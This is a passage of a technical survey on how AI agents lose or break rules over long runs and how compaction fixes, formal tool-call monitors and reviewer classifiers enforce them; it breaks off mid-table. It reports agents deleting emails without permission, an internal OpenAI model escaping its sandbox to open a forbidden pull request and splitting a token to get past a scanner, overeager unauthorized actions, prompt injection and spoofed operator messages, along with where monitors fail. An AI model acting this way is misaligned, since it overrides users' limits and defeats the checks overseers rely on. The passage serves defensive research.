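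In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message told it to continue but didn't authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%). These results make Yue's explanation plausible, though they can't show what happened in her inbox.

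When the researchers repeated the ban after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A summary can change the task as well as omit the ban. In one session, the summary turned "suggest what to delete" into a plan to delete promotional mail and spam. Repeating the ban then leaves the model with a task description that contradicts it.

### Constraint pinning

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps the rules out of compaction. The harness stores them separately, adds them back word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still in the context. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, with about 47 tokens of pinned text. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with pinning and 90% when the rule was in the uncompacted context without it.

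Wang and colleagues used a small language model to identify which sentences are rules. It reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting instruction into a list. The list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions, while ordinary summaries kept 1% to 12%. The compliance test was a choice between two answers, and with the summary alone compliance was about 54%, little better than guessing. Adding the list to the summary raised it to between 93% and 96%.

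Pinning works only for rules that the harness can quote. The harness could pin the sentence "do only what the customer asked", but R4 also depends on what the customer asked, which may be spread over thirty messages. Pinning also doesn't settle who may change a rule. When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and withdrew the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this to 10%. The model receives the rule and its supposed withdrawal as text in the same context, so Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate, trusted channel.

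A pinned rule is still only an instruction, and the model can fail to follow it. Code that blocks the forbidden call works regardless of what the context contains. A reviewer agent that reads the same shortened context will be missing the rule too.

### Rules that remain in the context

A harness can damage a rule without deleting it. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "policy-carriage integrity" for the requirement that a rule reach the model, be no weaker than the original, and be attached to the right object. A summary might turn "delete artifacts only if verification succeeds" into "clean up artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbids. It might also keep the rule intact but attach it to the wrong object, for example by recording the customer's approval of one refund as approval of another.

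Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded runs from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, while artificially increasing the pressure on the context. Rules in a protected part of the context remained intact. When he placed the same rules in the ordinary message history, the frameworks dropped them, weakened them, or kept them only by exceeding the context limit. The original runs had used at most about 11% of the available context, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

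Santos-Grueiro then tested behaviour in 90 runs with five models. No model proposed a forbidden action, even in the runs where the rule was missing or damaged. His final requests were neutral, such as "resolve the ticket", whereas Chen asked for the forbidden action itself, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If R3 disappears from the context, nothing goes wrong until somebody asks for a refund to be sent elsewhere. Chen's rates therefore apply only when someone requests what the rule forbids.

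An agent can also stop following a rule whose text hasn't changed. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this with 103 scenarios in which a user gives a task and a safety rule, turns to other things, and later asks the agent to resume the task. In matched runs, the later request either restated the rule or didn't, leaving it only in the earlier history. After a long history, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the request restated the rule and in 12.4% when it didn't. After a short history, the rate was 1.0% either way. Four other large models showed a similar gap after long histories, completing the task unsafely in under 3% of runs with the reminder and 9% to 10% without it. Since the reminder adds no new information, the result suggests that the models had access to the rule but often didn't apply it.

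Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that agents are especially prone to losing prohibitions. His 4,416 trials with 12 models simulate the debugging of a web application under three formatting requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time. The conversations reached at most about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context limits.

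Gamage suggests that a required phrase reminds the model of the rule each time it appears in a response, while obeying a ban adds no such reminder to the context. As the context grows, he suggests, it also draws the model's attention away from the original ban. The experiment didn't measure attention or establish how much of the difference repetition alone explains. Any bullet points the model has already written also remain in the context as examples to imitate.

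The general claim about prohibitions is weaker than the title suggests. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke any rule. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral also became less likely to obey a ban on code blocks, but it almost always obeyed the ban on the word "however". Some requirements failed too. Qwen 3.5 ended its responses with a required tag in fewer than half the trials at every depth. The rules concern formatting, and Gamage acknowledges that he has not tested whether a ban on revealing credentials would weaken in the same way. R1 is such a ban, so an operator who sees the agent still opening every message with the required greeting can't assume that it still follows R1.

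### Rules that the agent overrides

An agent can also break a rule that is clearly stated in its context, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Kamath and colleagues' PayPal test. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to do so. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates this with an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods.

OpenAI tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the contest's instructions, participants submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to the contest's public code on GitHub. The model ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened the pull request.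 Earlier models had tried less persistently and given up on that part of the task.

The model may not have overridden the Slack instruction. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so this one may have lost track of the restriction and followed the contest's instructions instead. In a second case, the model was trying to recover other participants' private solutions when a scanner blocked its attempt because it contained an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. The model stated in its comments and reasoning that the purpose was to get past the scanner. Forgetting can't explain this workaround, because it was a direct response to the block.

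OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better and added a monitoring system that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were low in severity.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) attributes the GitHub case to persistence combined with a goal that the agent couldn't reach within the rules. Developers train and prompt for persistence because it improves performance on long tasks. In the shop, the goal becomes impossible when the only refund the customer will accept is one that R3 forbids. The agent should then leave the task unfinished, but a harness that keeps telling it to continue makes that less likely. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) is designed to measure this effect. It gives the agent a task that conflicts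 with a rule and compares runs with and without pressure to finish. If pressure increases violations while the rule's wording and position stay the same, missing or distant rule text can't be the cause of the increase.

### How small risks add up over a run

Even a small chance of violation at each step becomes large over a long run. If the chance is $p$ at every step and the steps are independent, the agent keeps the rule for $n$ steps with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one violation is

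$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If an agent has a probability $p = 0.5\%$ of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability that it breaks the rule at least once in $n = 200$ steps is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. To keep that risk below 1%, $p$ would have to be about 0.005%, or one violation in 20,000 steps.

Independence between steps is a convenient assumption, but the result doesn't require it. Shen and colleagues show that if the chance of a violation at the next step is at least $p$ after every violation-free history, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ steps is at least $1-(1-p)^n$. However, real runs may not have such a constant minimum.

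Many steps offer no opportunity to break the rule. If only 10 of the 200 steps involve a refund, a 0.5% chance of breaking R3 at each of those gives a 4.9% chance of breaking it at least once.

The chance that an agent breaks a rule can also change during a run. Suppose it is 0.1% per step for the first 100 steps, until compaction deletes the rule, and 2% per step for the next 100. The chance of at least one violation in the 200 steps is then 88%. A developer who tested only the first 100 steps and extrapolated would have predicted 18%.

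Violations may also be concentrated in a few runs. Suppose the model misunderstands R3 in one run out of 200, breaks it at all 200 steps of that run, and never breaks it in the other runs. The average rate is still 0.5% per step and the expected number of violations is still one per run, but the chance that a given run contains a violation is only 0.5%, compared with about 63% when steps are independent.

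## Enforcing invariants with a monitor outside the model

A monitor runs in the harness and receives each tool call before the tool does. It checks the call against a formal version of the rule, then allows or blocks it. Compaction can't weaken the rule, because the monitor keeps its own copy of the rule and its own trace.

### Checking a proposed call

Suppose a customer begins by asking about order 4417, and the model immediately proposes to look it up. The monitor's trace is still empty. In formal notation, R1 is

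$$\forall t, o:\; \text{lookup}(t, o) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t,\, u:\; \text{identified}(t', u) \wedge \text{owner}(o) = u.$$

For every lookup of an order $o$ at step $t$, the identification tool must have returned a user $u$ at some earlier step $t'$, and $u$ must own $o$. The monitor appends the proposed lookup to a copy of the trace as step 1 and evaluates the formula. No step comes before step 1, so the formula is false, and no later step can make it true. The monitor therefore blocks the call.

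The harness sends the model the reason for the block. The model prompts the customer for an email address and calls the identification tool, which R1 doesn't restrict. The tool returns the user ana_17. The model then proposes the lookup again, as step 2, and the monitor reads the owner of order 4417 from the shop's database. If the owner is ana_17, the lookup runs, but if the order belongs to a friend of hers, the monitor blocks it again.

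The monitor can check R3 without any history. When the model proposes to refund $80 to a PayPal account, the monitor reads the order's payment method, finds a credit card, and blocks the refund because the destination is neither that card nor an existing gift card.

After the monitor blocks a call, the harness can return an error and let the run continue, hand the case to a person, or have the model generate a different call before the run goes any further. Agent-C, a system Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, takes the last approach.

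### How Agent-C finds a permitted call

Agent-C's rule language has five predicates. *Before* requires an earlier call, as in R1, and *After* requires a later one, such as closing each file the agent opens. *Seq* requires two calls to occur in a given order somewhere in the run. *Forall* and *Exists* constrain a tool's arguments. A rule can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to the current contents of the database, through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply for database access.

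Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which gives formulas like the one for R1. It also turns the trace, including the proposed call, into a formula that lists what happened at each step. Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers and text can be true, then determines whether

$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!]$$

is satisfiable, where $\tau$ is the trace and $\Psi$ the set of rules. The formula leaves all later steps open, so the query amounts to whether any continuation of the run could still obey the rules. An *After* rule therefore doesn't stop the agent from opening a file, since it can close the file later. When the agent wants to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and repeats the query, and this time a missing call makes the formula unsatisfiable.

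With open-weight models, Agent-C intervenes while the model is generating a tool call. The model produces the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of an amount, Agent-C deletes only that argument and has the model generate it again. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the facts it needs from the database and queries the solver. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it back to the tool's name, makes the rejected text less likely, and lets the model try again. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the context and the run continues without the call.

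Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so this method doesn't work with closed models. For these, Agent-C waits for the whole call, checks it, and, if it breaks a rule, discards it and sends the entire prompt again. This enforces the rules just as strictly but uses more tokens. When Kamath and colleagues ran both versions with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the version that checks whole calls used 68% more input tokens on airline tasks and more than twice as many output tokens. Its success rate was 36.7% on those tasks, compared with 39.3% for the other version, and 36.5% on retail tasks, compared with 42.1%.

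### Results on τ-bench

The main test used 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks and 34 adversarial ones, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Task success is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
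|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 66.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

The adversarial tasks lower the conformance figures considerably. Without Agent-C, both models followed the rules about 86% of the time on the ordinary tasks, but Claude followed them in only four of the 17 adversarial retail tasks and completed the harmful request in five. With Agent-C, neither model completed any of the harmful requests.

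The rise in task success that Kamath and colleagues report is harder to interpret, because a task counts as a failure if the agent broke a rule while completing it. Without Agent-C, Claude broke a rule in 23 of the 165 ordinary tasks. Agent-C prevented these violations, but the number of successful tasks rose by only about five.

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guardrails, though only on Qwen3 models. AgentSpec applies fixed rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. DynaGuard is the language-model judge that let an agent break R1 in the τ-bench task described earlier. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks:

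| Guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail success | Airline conformance | Airline success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard doubled conformance on the retail tasks but cut task success by more than half, presumably because it also blocked acceptable calls. AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C on the airline tasks but let the agent break a rule in a fifth of them. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and its developers might have got better results. Agent-C's checks also increased the average task time from 333 seconds with no guardrail to 480 seconds.

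### Why conformance is 100%

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace obeys the rules and Agent-C releases a tool call, the extended trace obeys them too. The proof is short, because the algorithm releases a call only after the solver has accepted it. The empty trace obeys any set of rules that some run could satisfy, so by induction every later trace does as well. (For complete runs, the guarantee excludes those that Agent-C marks as errors because a required call is missing.)

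If the scoring uses the same rules as the monitor, only a bug could bring conformance below 100%. The 100% figure therefore confirms that the software works, but badly chosen rules would have produced the same figure. Task success is more informative, since a monitor that blocked every call would also reach 100% conformance.

An agent can likewise satisfy a rule by doing nothing. Elkoussy tested the rule that every file or function named in an answer must appear in an earlier tool result. A refusal passes because it names no files or functions. With a stricter prompt to answer only from retrieved evidence, more of two large models' answers passed, but most of the additional ones were refusals.

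### One specification before, during and after a run

Agent-C's rules control what the agent may do during a run. Elkoussy's AgentLTL (July 2026) uses one set of rules to score finished runs, block calls during a run, and train a model. Each rule has a weight, and a run's score is the total weight of the rules it obeyed divided by the total weight of all the rules. A run that breaks one minor rule therefore scores higher than a run that ignores the procedure, which makes the score usable as a training reward.

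Elkoussy trained Qwen3-4B on 300 simple synthetic tasks. On task patterns absent from the training data, its compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its share of correct answers from 8% to 46%. The compliance score made up only half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference run, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rules contributed. Training also doesn't guarantee that a given call follows the rules, but a monitor should need to block a trained agent less often.

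If the tests and the monitor share one specification, they can't end up checking different rules. But a mistake in a rule then affects both, and if the rule serves as a reward, the model learns the mistake. Elkoussy acknowledges that the work does not address how such errors spread.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same rules to block calls and to evaluate recorded runs. It also distinguishes the agent's obligations from those of its environment. Each contract has an assumption, for example that a policy service supplies valid refund authorizations, and a guarantee, for example that the agent refunds no more than the authorized amount. If the service returns invalid data, the monitor reports a failed assumption, so the operator knows to repair the service rather than change the agent.

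They tested their system, ContrAgent, on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, some of which forbid what the customer wants. These are the averages over seven domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Reviewer agent judges each call | 24% | 98% |
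| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks this way and all of them under ContrAgent. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks under ContrAgent, since a monitor can't make an agent more capable. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent was developed from that company's software, so an independent replication would be useful.

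### Following a sequence of events

Elkoussy's and Xiao and colleagues' monitors take most of their facts directly from tool calls. Alamdari and colleagues also cover rules about free text, with a language model labelling the events. The algorithm that applies a rule to these labels, called progression, rewrites the rule after every step so that it states what the rest of the run must satisfy. Take the rule that a receipt must follow every refund:

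$$\Box(\text{refund} \to \Diamond\,\text{receipt}).$$

After a refund without a receipt, the remaining requirement is

$$\Diamond\,\text{receipt} \;\wedge\; \Box(\text{refund} \to \Diamond\,\text{receipt}),$$

and once the agent has sent the receipt, it is the original rule again. If the formula ever reduces to "false", the agent has broken the rule beyond repair. The monitor doesn't need to reread the trace, because the formula contains everything that still matters. ContrAgent uses the same technique, so the cost of a check doesn't grow with the length of the run.

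A language model that judges the whole log has to find the refund and the receipt itself. In controlled experiments, Alamdari and colleagues found that models became markedly less accurate at this kind of temporal reasoning as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules and facts to follow increased. Progression works equally well whether the receipt comes 5 or 500 steps after the refund.

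The comparison somewhat favours the formal method. Alamdari and colleagues treated their own monitor's verdict, given perfect labels, as the correct answer, while the judges read the rules in English. A judge that interpreted an ambiguous rule differently from the formula would therefore be marked wrong. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests a sensible division of labour in which a model recognizes individual events and code tracks their order.

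### Predicting violations

Some violations become inevitable before any single call looks wrong, as in the earlier stove example. To prevent them, a monitor has to estimate the risk and act early.

Alamdari and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to break a rule by having it generate several continuations and counting how many break the rule. If the share exceeds a threshold, the monitor generates a new output, adds a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or takes the next output from a safer model. They report that the method significantly reduced violations and largely preserved task performance. It requires extra model calls, and a reminder only makes a violation less likely.

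ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, estimates risk from past runs instead. It reduces each run to a series of abstract states, such as "stove on, agent in hallway", and estimates how often one state leads to another. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose 200 past runs of the shop's agent reached the state "card expired, customer refuses gift card", and in 30 of them the agent then tried to send the refund elsewhere. The estimated risk is 15%, so a monitor with a 10% threshold would hand the case to a person at that point. The estimate takes under 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for driving agents.

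ProbGuard also estimates how far the learned probabilities may be from the true ones, given the number of recorded runs. This estimate holds only if future runs resemble the recorded ones, so a shop that replaces its model would have to collect new runs. For R3, prediction can at most supplement an ordinary check, which can block the proposed call with certainty because the call already contains the forbidden destination.

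### Tracking where data came from

Rules about the order of calls don't help much when an attacker chooses the arguments. In a prompt injection, text in an email or web page instructs the agent, for example, to pay the attacker. To stop such attacks, CaMeL and several related systems from 2025 (RTBAS, Fides and Progent) track data and privileges through the run, so a rule can depend on where a payment's destination came from. Xiao and colleagues tested a simple version on recorded attacks against GPT-4o. Their monitor treated a value as untrusted if a tool result had introduced it and the user hadn't mentioned it. It blocked actions directed at untrusted targets unless they were on the task's list of legitimate targets. The share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, but the monitor also caused one ordinary task to fail. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's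 reference solutions, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have. The monitor also compared only the values themselves, so it would miss a destination that the model had rewritten.

### Actions that bypass the monitor

The guarantee for R1 covers only lookups that pass through the monitor. An agent that can run arbitrary programs may reach the database another way, as OpenAI's internal model found a way out of its sandbox. The best defense is to keep the database password and the payment credentials in the harness. A request that bypasses the monitor then fails because the agent can't log in.

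Messages are harder to control. Agent-C's traces leave them out, so its rules can't stop the agent from promising a refund that R3 forbids. In the prompt-injection test, 82% of the attacks that Xiao and colleagues' monitor missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only made the agent write something in its reply. The harness can also pass messages through the monitor. ContrAgent's rules can search them for patterns such as a card number, but a pattern won't match a promise that the agent phrases in an unexpected way.

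The monitor also depends on the harness to report every event correctly. Xiao and colleagues assume it does and leave protecting the reporting channel to others.

### Errors in what the monitor reads

Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the database while Agent-C is running. That assumption fails in a shop where clerks also issue refunds, so the payment tool still needs to check R2.

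A second problem arises when the agent supplies the facts. The τ-bench policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes. Because messages aren't in the trace, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed that only records the customer's approval. A rule can then require this call before the change. But the agent makes the call, and if it misreads "let me think about it" as a yes, it will record an approval that the customer never gave. The run will still count as conforming because the trace contains the required call. A confirmation button would solve this, because the record would come from the customer.

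Labels produced by a model have the same weakness. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never wrongly reports a violation or a success if the labels are perfect. But if a labeller has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in 200 steps is 87%. Many of these errors won't affect a rule, but one that wrongly marks a customer as identified could disable R1 for the rest of the run. It is therefore safer to take facts from tool names, arguments and database fields where possible, and to use a model's labels only for the rest.

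### The specification gap

A monitor can also enforce the wrong rule even when it works perfectly. The specification gap is the difference between what a formal rule permits and what its author meant. Agent-C's version of R1, as printed in the paper's introductory example, accepts only identification by email, although the policy also allows a name and postcode. On its own, this rule would block customers who identify themselves correctly. Its version of R3 is too permissive because it accepts any gift card, existing or not.

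Resampling can make the second kind of error worse. When Agent-C rejects a PayPal refund, the model generates other calls until one passes. If the rule has a gap, the call that passes may be one the rule should have blocked, such as a refund to a gift card that doesn't exist. In τ-bench the refund tool would reject that card, but a shop can't count on a second check behind every rule.

Xiao and colleagues' worked example limits a refund to $42 and blocks a proposed refund of $50. As written, the limit applies to each call separately. If it is meant to cover the whole order, the rule needs a running total, as R2 does.

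A monitor can also miss violations because it lacks a rule for them. Xiao and colleagues applied their SOPBench contracts to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models and caught 75% of them. Correcting the most influential fact in the traces raised the share caught only to 75.4%. They conclude that nearly all the uncaught runs broke requirements that no contract covered.

Even a rule that matches the policy exactly may not measure what matters to the operator. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the policies forbid the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs. When Xiao and colleagues counted this rule, the share of tasks the model completed without a violation in all four attempts was 0%. When they left it out, the share was between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain.

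Writing the rules takes expertise, but a model can draft them. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft rules from the retail policy, then used them to monitor Qwen3-8B. Conformance was 100% and task success was 42.1%, the same as with the handwritten rules. Equal task success suggests that the drafted rules didn't block much that the handwritten ones allow. It is weaker evidence that they block everything they should, because ordinary customers rarely test the limits of a policy. The drafts contained some unnecessary checks, which are less dangerous than missing ones.

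A misreading is easier to correct in a drafted rule than during a run, since a person can inspect the rule once, before the agent starts. Xiao and colleagues translate each drafted formula back into English for this inspection and search the whole set for rules that contradict each other. The search can't find a wrong rule that is consistent with the others. Replaying old runs helps find such rules, especially if the shop adds some runs in which a customer tries to get around the policy.

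### Blocked agents and lost task success

Blocking an action can make the agent fail its task, though the average results so far are reassuring. Task success rose with Agent-C on both closed models and fell by one percentage point with ContrAgent. The effect also depends on what happens after a block. In the SOPBench healthcare tasks, the agent was given the reason for the block and could try again, but it didn't, and the share of permitted tasks it completed fell from 90% to 83%. ContrAgent's error messages can include the required next step, such as checking the policy before issuing the refund, so the agent at least knows how to continue.

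Elkoussy compared two responses to violations on seven models. The lenient one blocks a call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. With it, average compliance rose for five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and fell slightly for two that already scored well. The strict one ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower with it than with no monitor, because an agent that is stopped early also misses its remaining required steps. The lenient response can't enforce R3, since an insistent customer might get the agent to repeat the forbidden refund. R3 needs a permanent block on the refund, but the run can continue.

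Elkoussy points out that stopping in the middle of a transaction can itself do damage. If the agent has cancelled the customer's order and the monitor then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the lamp nor the money. The harness can avoid this by checking the cancellation and the refund together before executing either. If that isn't possible, it needs a way to reverse the cancellation or pass the case to a clerk.

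The remaining objection is that some rules have no adequate formal version. Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent on R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent runs, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe runs and did better overall than GPT-4o as a judge, but a Gemini-based system with a memory of earlier cases did better still. The runs that ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of what the text meant, which a check on tool calls can't determine. R4 has the same difficulty, because the evidence of what the customer asked for is in the conversation.

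## How models are made to check their own actions

A language model or a person has to read the conversation to check R4. Suppose Ana has three open orders and writes, "The lamp arrived broken. Cancel it all." She means the order with the lamp and the kettle, but the agent proposes to cancel all three orders. She has identified herself, the orders are hers and the money would go back to her card, so the proposal breaks only R4.

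Overeager behaviour in a coding agent means completing the task but also doing things the user never authorized. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four agents deleted an old configuration file when asked to tidy up a project. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Its scenarios are designed to provoke such actions, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

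### Six forms of self-check

The forms differ in when the check happens and what information it uses.

| Form | When | Input to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Critique in the same turn | Before the model issues the call | The whole context and the model's reasoning so far |
| Follow-up question | After the model has proposed the call | The whole context, including the proposal |
| Fresh session with the same model | After the proposal | Whatever the harness selects, such as the customer's messages and the call |
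| Reviewer agent | After the proposal, with the power to block it | Selected parts of the trace and a written policy |
| Tests the agent writes | Usually after a change | The resulting state, which the test code compares with an expected one |
| Report of the model's own violations | After the run | The run and a request to list what the model should have done |

In a same-turn critique, an agent that has misread a request can repeat the mistake when it checks its plan. It might write "she said all, so all three orders" and then issue the cancellations. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses which found that most such passages in models' reasoning are "fake verification", meaning that they look like checks but have little effect on the final answer.

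The harness holds the call and sends the model a follow-up question: "Did the customer request each of these cancellations?" The model now has to consider the orders one by one, which it may not have done before. But its context still contains its earlier statement that Ana wants everything cancelled.

A fresh session contains only what the harness puts there. If the model sees just Ana's message and the three proposed cancellations, it may notice that she mentioned only a lamp. But missing context can mislead it. If Ana had explained ten messages earlier that she was moving abroad and wanted no more deliveries, cancelling everything would be right, and the model might block it without seeing that message.

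A reviewer agent is a fresh session that also has a policy and the authority to block actions. The policy could forbid cancelling any order the customer hasn't named and require the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. The reviewer can then block the proposal without working out what Ana meant, because it only has to notice that she didn't name the other two orders.

An agent can also write a test that checks, for example, that Ana has no open orders after the cancellations. This would reveal a cancellation that failed to go through but not the misunderstanding, because the agent derived the expected result from the same misreading. The tests can also be faulty. In one software project, Quay, *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) rates 24 of 233 tests (10.3%) by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models as critically flawed, compared with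 8 of 214 (3.7%) by later models. Some of the improvement may come from differences in the code being tested.

A report made after the run is too late to save Ana's other two orders, unless the shop can reinstate them. OpenAI calls its version of such a report a confession, which is discussed below.

### Is judging easier than doing?

All these forms of checking, except the report after the run, assume that judging an action is easier than choosing it, and there are reasons to expect this. To settle a complaint, for example, the agent has to find the orders, apply the policy, choose a tool and fill in the arguments, while the checker only has to answer yes or no about one complete tool call.

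The checker also has no task to complete. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that an agent optimized to finish the user's task is under pressure to treat a required approval as an obstacle. A separate checker that only approves or denies doesn't have that pressure, even if it understands the request no better than the agent does.

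For R4, the checker's task is only slightly easier than the agent's. Nearly all the difficulty is in working out what Ana wants, since cancelling the orders is then trivial. The checker has to work that out too, unless its policy lets it insist on a clearer request.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a system that delegates most of the decisions to a model. A proposed tool call goes through these steps:

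1. The harness applies fixed rules. The user's own rules that deny an action or require a prompt still take effect before any model is involved. Tools that can only read or search run without review. Auto mode suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
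3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which at launch was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the classifier receives the same input again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
4. If the classifier denies the call, the harness returns the reason to the agent and instructs it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

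The classifier's instructions include more than twenty block rules, a few exceptions and a test of what the user authorized. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant another job, or the one the agent picked may belong to somebody else.

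The classifier originally received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into approving an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removed tool results because attackers' instructions usually enter through them. In Anthropic's tests, adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving the classifier only the tool calls produced the fewest false negatives, but it then blocked things users had plainly requested.

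In the shop, such a classifier would receive Ana's message and the three order numbers, but not the tool result that shows which order contains the lamp. It could still block the call because she hadn't named three orders. But if the agent had proposed to cancel only one order, the classifier couldn't tell whether it was the right one. Anthropic accepts this limitation, even though it means the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up when the user never mentioned it.

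Delegation creates another problem for R4. When an agent gives part of a task to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's context, so a mistaken instruction looks like a request from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the agent delegates, while the user's words are still available. A second check reviews the subagent's actions before its results return, but it can only add a warning.

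### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic's classifier had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out violations that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

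The quick verdict alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the reasoning step removed nearly all the false positives but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. More than half of these misses were therefore actions that the classifier had first flagged and then let through after reasoning.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but accepted evidence of consent that didn't cover the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. The classifier was better at recognizing a destructive command than at deciding whether the user had asked for it, and the second judgment is the one that matters for R4. Anthropic tried to correct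 this with different instructions, but the drawbacks of each outweighed the benefits.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belonged to other people or other tickets. The researchers fixed in advance which items each request covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the tasks in isolated copies of the environment and took 253 actions that would change something:

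| | Unauthorized actions | Let through | Authorized actions | Blocked |
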